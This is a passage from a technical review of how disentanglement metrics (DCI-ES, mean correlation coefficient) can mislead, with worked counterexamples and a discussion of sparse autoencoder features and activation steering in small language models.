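The proofs require K = L, which none of the learned codes in the six-code comparison satisfies. They also require exactly perfect scores and give no bound on how far a code with a D of 0.95 can be from the true factors. However, even slight mixing lowers D noticeably. With two factors, a 99/1 split of importance in each row reduces it to 0.92. The nonlinear proof also assumes continuous factors, but five of the seven factors in MPI3D-Real take only two to six values.

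The condition on R is harder to check. *DCI-ES* warns that SAGE, its own method for neural-network probes, may break it, because a variable that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts can average out to zero. This can happen even with a linear probe and independent factors. Take the code c_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and c_2 = z_2, whose first variable mixes the two factors equally. The probe recovers z_1 exactly as √2·c_1 − c_2. Here, SAGE's way of filling in a missing variable amounts to setting it to zero:

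| Variables available | Prediction of z_1 | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| c_1 only | z_1 + z_2 | 1 |
| c_2 only | −z_2 | 2 |
| Both | z_1 | 0 |

In the probe for z_1, adding c_2 first raises the loss by 1, and adding it after c_1 lowers the loss by 1. These changes average to zero, so c_2 gets zero importance even though the probe needs it. The probe for z_2 uses only c_2. R is therefore a permutation matrix and D, C, I and E all equal 1, yet the code does not match the true factors, even allowing for changes of sign and order. If the evaluator uses the linear probe's weights as importances instead, D falls to 0.38.

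Filling in missing variables with values that fit the remaining ones would also detect the mixture. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that, with squared error, the resulting importance is never negative and is zero only if the variable adds nothing to any set of the others. In the example, c_2 would get a quarter of the importance for z_1. But this version can assign importance to variables that the probe ignores, so a perfect code can score below 1 when the factors are correlated.

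Permutation importance is simpler. It shuffles one variable's values across the dataset and measures how much the loss rises. When I = 1, the loss starts at zero and can only rise, so a variable's helpful and harmful effects cannot cancel. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion find that permutation importance meets a closely related requirement. They also consider the sampling that DCI-ES uses with SAGE suitable, but the example above is a reason not to rely on it here.

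Random forests meet the condition on R, since a variable gets zero importance only if no tree splits on it. But a forest is not an invertible function, so the nonlinear proof does not cover it. Suppose two factors take whole values from 0 to 9, with c_1 = z_1 + 10z_2 and c_2 = z_2. A decision tree can predict z_1 from the last digit of c_1, and z_2 from c_2. D, C and I are then all 1, although c_1 contains both factors. So perfect scores from a forest show that the forest can predict each factor from its own code variable, but that variable may also carry other factors. *DCI-ES* still describes forests as a reasonable choice in practice, where factors are often categorical.

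### The mean correlation coefficient

Identifiability researchers report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) more often than DCI. A literature search in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi et al.) found 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used R² (the share of each factor's variance that a regression on the code explains) and two used DCI.

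*ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes how to calculate MCC. The evaluator correlates every code variable with every factor, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages the matched absolute values. The table compares MCC with the DCI-ES scores for four invented codes. Each has two independent Gaussian factors, and SAGE supplies the importances.

| Code | D | C | I | E | MCC |
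|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Factors plus equally strong noise | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cube of each factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | Below 1 | 0.77 |
| (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and z_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

The DCI-ES scores distinguish a rotation, which loses no information, from noise that destroys half the variance, but MCC does not. This supports the claim in *DCI-ES* that its scores give a more detailed picture. In the last row, however, only MCC reveals the mixing.

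The cubes show that plain MCC is too strict when the aim is recovery up to one function per factor. Transforming each variable separately leaves MCC unchanged only if the transformations are linear, although *ICE-BeeM* describes MCC as unaffected by separate transformations. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) points out that a variable and its square can have zero correlation. It first matches the variables, then trains a small network on each pair to remove the nonlinearity, and computes the correlation on held-out data. Rank correlation is enough for functions that only rise or only fall.

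*I Don't Need u* (2021) tests for recovery up to a linear map by computing MCC after linearly aligning the two sets of variables. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses plain MCC to measure recovery of individual factors, and R² after alignment to measure a weaker form of recovery. Any fitted alignment needs held-out data for evaluation, and *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) fits the alignment on half the samples and reports MCC on the other half.

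Unlike DCI-ES, MCC can also compare two codes from separate training runs, as *ICE-BeeM* does with real images whose factors nobody knows. A high value shows that training is consistent, though both runs could learn the same wrong factors.

### Stress tests on constructed codes

In February 2026 Joshi and colleagues tested MCC, R² and D, but not E, on codes they built directly from known factors, so that any wrong score would come from the metric rather than from poor training. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

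Correlated factors distort MCC and D in opposite directions. One formula that Joshi and colleagues derive covers two code variables, each equal to one factor plus a fraction of the other. If the fraction is a half, each variable's correlation with its main factor rises from 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated to 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed code.

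D can fall when one factor is a fixed function of another. I and S would not reveal this cause, so an evaluator has to check the correlations between the factors. D was also close to zero for any substantial amount of linear mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as a fault, much as Carbonneau and colleagues did with rotations. I and E would show that the information is still there.

Wide codes can inflate D. For a linear mixture of all the factors, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 code variables per factor to about 0.80 with ten. The mixing was just as thorough, but a probe given 50 variables can probably predict each factor from a different few. I does not reveal this inflation, because the code contains every factor, but S falls from 0.67 to 0.1, which shows that the equal-size proofs do not apply. But when several variables jointly encoded each factor without mixing it with others, D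 stayed near 1, while MCC fell from about 0.85 with two variables per factor to about 0.65 with ten.

Pure noise should score zero, but with half as many code variables as samples, its MCC was 0.83. D rose moderately, and R² stayed near zero. The informativeness score, I, would expose this failure, as R² did. Joshi and colleagues attribute the high MCC to the ratio of variables to samples and distrust MCC when the ratio exceeds 0.1. But the ratio is only a rough guide. They estimate the score for noise as √(2 log L / n) for L variables and n samples, which is 0.11 for 500 variables and 1,000 samples, also a ratio of 0.5. Reporting the score of a random code of the same size, as they advise, is safer than using any fixed threshold.

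The paper is inconsistent about codes that leave factors out. In its opening figure and a formal proposition, D stays at 1 even when the code drops nine of ten independent factors, but the caption of a later figure describes D as declining steadily. The scaling of R can explain the difference. The proposition leaves the columns unscaled, so a factor that no variable predicts has a column of almost zero and adds almost nothing to the weighted average. DCI-ES scales every column to sum to one, so a lost factor has as much total importance as any other.

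Suppose the code keeps L of K factors perfectly and the importances for each lost factor spread evenly over the L variables. Each row then has a 1 for its own factor and 1/L for each of the K − L lost ones. Putting these entries into the formula for D gives (L/K) log_K L, and C is L/K. For ten factors:

| Factors kept | D, unscaled columns | D, scaled columns | C, scaled columns | I | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
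| 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |

The I column assumes a loss of 1 for a probe that always guesses a factor's mean. With scaled columns, D declines steadily, as in the caption, so the two statements probably describe two versions of the score. The missing factors show up in I and S in either version. Scaling also fails if Lasso sets every weight for a lost factor to zero, because the column's total is then zero and can't be used as a divisor. If the evaluator leaves that column at zero, D stays at 1, as in the unscaled version.

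## Whether the scores predict usefulness

People use learned codes in two ways that need different properties. They feed the whole code to a simple probe to solve a further task, or they change a single code variable to alter one property of a model's output. In the *DCI-ES* experiment, high explicitness (E) was associated with success at probing. When Mueller and colleagues tested changes to single variables in language models, high disentanglement (D), informativeness (I) and E did not guarantee success.

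### Further tasks with simple probes

For the *DCI-ES* experiment, the researchers trained three types of model on MPI3D, each at two code sizes with five random seeds per size, giving 30 codes. They built 14 synthetic tasks from the factors, solved them with low-capacity probes and correlated performance with the scores.

With neural-network probes, performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness (E), 0.47 with informativeness (I) and only 0.15 with disentanglement (D). With random forests, the correlations were 0.88 for E and 0.80 for D, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the codes, was slightly higher for D (0.81) than for E (0.78). The paper also reports a correlation of 0.28 for completeness (C), but this is probably a misprint, because it doesn't match its p-value or the correlations for the separate tasks, which are 0.04 and 0.00.

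Thirty codes are too few to establish small differences between the correlations. If each code counts as an independent data point, the 95 per cent confidence intervals with forests run from 0.62 to 0.90 for D and from 0.76 to 0.94 for E, so neither is clearly the better predictor. The gap between 0.96 and 0.15 with neural networks is much too large to be due to chance. But codes that differ only in their seed tend to be similar, so the effective sample size is closer to six, the number of combinations of model type and size. Code size could also account for part of the correlation, because wider codes tend to have a higher E.

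The design of the tasks favours E as well. They ask for linear mixes of the factors, or for whether a value passes a threshold. Suppose a task is to predict

y = Σ_j a_j z_j

and a linear probe predicts each factor z_j as w_jᵀc, with error e_j. A linear probe with weights Σ_j a_j w_j then predicts y with error Σ_j a_j e_j. If a linear probe predicts the factors well, another linear probe will do well on every such task, whatever the code's D. The linearly mixed factors, whose D is 0 in theory, would solve all of these tasks perfectly. Forests handle such mixtures less well and benefit from a code that keeps the factors apart, which probably explains why D predicts so much better with them.

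This raises the question of whether E adds anything to the loss of the smallest probe, which is the first point on the loss-capacity curve. Take two invented codes, with capacities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline loss of 1:

| Code | Losses | E |
|---|---|---|
| Fast improver | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Slow improver | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.53 |

Two representations can have very different E scores and still be equally good for someone who only uses the smallest probe. The reported correlations include no linear-probe baseline, so they do not show that the rest of the loss-capacity curve helps to predict performance. Ridgeway and Mozer's linear-classifier score would be a natural baseline and would take much less computation. The correlation would also weaken in a collection that included very noisy representations, since pure noise has an E of 1.

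*DCI-ES* treats ease of use as relative to the intended use, so a high correlation on one task need not carry over to others. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) describes a test in which a random forest predicted a factor from a single code variable after training on only 1,000 samples. When the factors were independent, most of the disentanglement metrics it compared had moderate to high rank correlations with accuracy. This task favors codes that put each factor in a single variable. In Mahon and colleagues' test on unseen combinations of shape and size, D, C and I were all only moderate predictors.

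### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a language model represents and where. Many of them use sparse autoencoders for this. In the simplest version, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

where h is the vector of activations that passes between two layers of the model, f is the list of features and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activity of the features. For DCI-ES, the features are the code variables and the labelled concepts are the factors.

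Mueller and colleagues released their study in December 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2026. They used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and more than 382,000 training sentences from a hand-written grammar. The grammar let them control how often values of the four labelled concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain) occurred together, for example how often sentences with positive sentiment were in the science domain.

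They compared four main types of sparse autoencoder. The ReLU type is the one described above. Top-K keeps only the k most active features, and SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between the activations of two sentences.

All four types had a high D and a low C, which is the pattern to expect from *feature splitting*, where several features share one concept. Each feature still responds to a single concept, so D stays high, but the concept's importance is spread over several features, which lowers C. When m of the L features share a concept equally,

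C_j = 1 − log_L m

For an autoencoder with 10,000 features, this gives:

| Features sharing the concept | C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |

To measure the splitting directly, Mueller and colleagues trained linear probes that could use at most k features and raised k until the results levelled off. This generally took about ten features, but results for the ReLU autoencoders had not levelled off even at 50. As the table shows, ten equally important features would not make C very low in a code this wide. C measures how widely an unrestricted probe spreads importance, including many small entries, so the restricted probes are a better guide to how few features are enough for a concept.

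Splitting a concept across features is also sometimes reasonable. Domain has four values (news, science, fantasy and other), so an autoencoder with a clean feature for each would still have a C below 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the concepts may need more than one dimension. The ReLU autoencoders were not very sparse either. On Pythia-70M, only 54 to 59 per cent of their features were inactive, against about 98 per cent for Top-K, so their results may not apply to sparser autoencoders.

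A sparse autoencoder's high scores should be compared with those of one that has learned less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys controls in which part of the autoencoder stays at or near its random starting values. These controls scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, on a test of how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active. When a probe could use only the single best feature for a concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. These small gaps are a reason to run the same control before crediting a high D to training, although neither test is part of DCI-ES.

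A high E does not make the features better inputs for a classifier either. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in each of four settings: scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels, and a shift between training and test data.

### The claim of recovery up to a linear map

Mueller and colleagues conclude too much from the high I and E scores when they say that each sparse autoencoder recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map. Even with perfect scores, the proof applies only when there are as many code variables as factors, because only a square weight matrix can have an inverse. These autoencoders have far more features than there are concepts.

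A code can have perfect I and E scores without being a linear map of the factors. For example, if a code's three variables are two factors and the length of the sentence, a linear probe reads both factors perfectly, so I and E are 1, but the factors do not determine the length. An autoencoder with thousands of features has far more room for such extra content. *Who Guards the Guardians?*, which shares three authors with the study, states that the standard definition of recovery up to a linear map assumes equal dimensions.

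The measured scores were also high but not perfect, and I was measured as a classifier's accuracy. A classifier can label every sentence correctly without its output being equal to the factor, because the output only has to be on the right side of a boundary. The results therefore support only the claim that a linear probe can read the four concepts from the features. Mueller and colleagues warn that steering need not work even when I and E are both 1, because a single feature may mix several concepts.

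### Steering one feature at a time

*Steering* means changing a model's internal activations to change its output. In Mueller and colleagues' test, steering towards a concept value such as "science" works as follows:

1. Choose the top feature for that value.
2. Set this feature to five times its highest activation in the training data.
3. Decode the changed features into an activation vector, and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so that nothing else changes.
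4. Run the rest of the model, and use probes on its final layer to measure the change in every concept.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing the top feature. One takes the feature that correlates most strongly with the label. The other multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient, which estimates how much the feature affects the final probe. The two methods gave similar patterns, but the second had slightly more side effects.

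Write Δ(a→b) for the change in the log-probability of b when the experimenter steers with a's top feature. The study defines two ratios for a concept value a:

Independence = |Δ(a→a)| / Σ_b |Δ(b→a)|

Selectivity = |Δ(a→a)| / Σ_b |Δ(a→b)|

Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, because an increase in one value, such as science, should reduce another, such as news. Independence is high when only a's own feature moves a, and selectivity is high when that feature moves nothing else. Neither ratio has an upper limit, and a value of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the unrelated effects combined.

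These are the means when science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1 in the training data, with the highest value in brackets:

| Model and ratio | ReLU | Top-K | Sparse shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, independence | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.28 (0.76) |
| Pythia-70M, selectivity | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.33 (0.85) |
| Gemma-2-2B, independence | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
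| Gemma-2-2B, selectivity | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.30 (0.75) |

The four concepts have eleven values between them, eight of which are unrelated to any given sentiment value. A feature that moved every value equally would therefore have a selectivity of 1/8, or about 0.13. The measured means are roughly two to three times that. At a selectivity of 0.25, each unrelated value moves about half as much as the intended one on average. The ratios somewhat understate selectivity, because a shift towards the active voice is also a shift away from the passive, and the sum counts both. Even so, typical features were far from selective, and only the best ones did much better.

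Correlated training data does not explain the side effects. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, no mean fell by more than 0.05, and some rose. The final-layer probes are also an unlikely cause, since each was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. The steering strength may have contributed, because five times a feature's highest activation is well outside the range that ordinary text produces. Weaker steering might have had fewer side effects. The sparse shift column is not directly comparable with the others, because those autoencoders learned from the final layer and the others from a middle one.

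The researchers also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 in nearly every test. They call such features *disjoint*. Disjoint features can still affect concepts other than their own. Suppose the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, while the positive-sentiment feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 4 and of science by 1. If using both raises science by 4 and positive sentiment by 5, the features are disjoint because their effects add exactly.

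### Why a high D did not ensure clean steering

Steering changes a feature to alter the model's output, but D depends only on what the feature reveals about a sentence the model has read. A feature may be active only for science sentences, while the direction the decoder adds for it also pushes the output towards positive sentiment. The importance matrix contains no information about that direction. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

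Low C is a separate problem because if ten features share a concept, raising one may not be enough to change the concept in every context. C gives some indication of this problem, but it doesn't measure effects on other concepts.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) looked for properties that do predict clean steering. It covered 300 features in each of four language models, including Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used a gentler intervention that adds each feature's decoder direction once. It measured whether the effect was consistent across contexts and how far it spread to other features. Statistics available before steering predicted both to some degree, though only weakly in Gemma-2-2B. These statistics included how crowded a feature's decoder direction is by others, how often features are active together and which output words the direction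 favours directly.

Crowding best predicted the spread in GPT-2-small, while the direct effect on output words best predicted it in Pythia-70M. Duan then used the predictions to choose features for steering in new contexts. In GPT-2-small, the chosen features had more consistent effects and fewer side effects than features predicted to do poorly. In Pythia-70M, only the gain in consistency was statistically clear, and in Llama-3.1-8B only the reduction in side effects.

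Tests that change features can also mislead. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of one such test, which deletes the features a probe chooses and scores the change in the probe's accuracy. On synthetic data, an ideal code with the exact values of 4,096 true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Like D, a steering test therefore needs a control with a known right answer.
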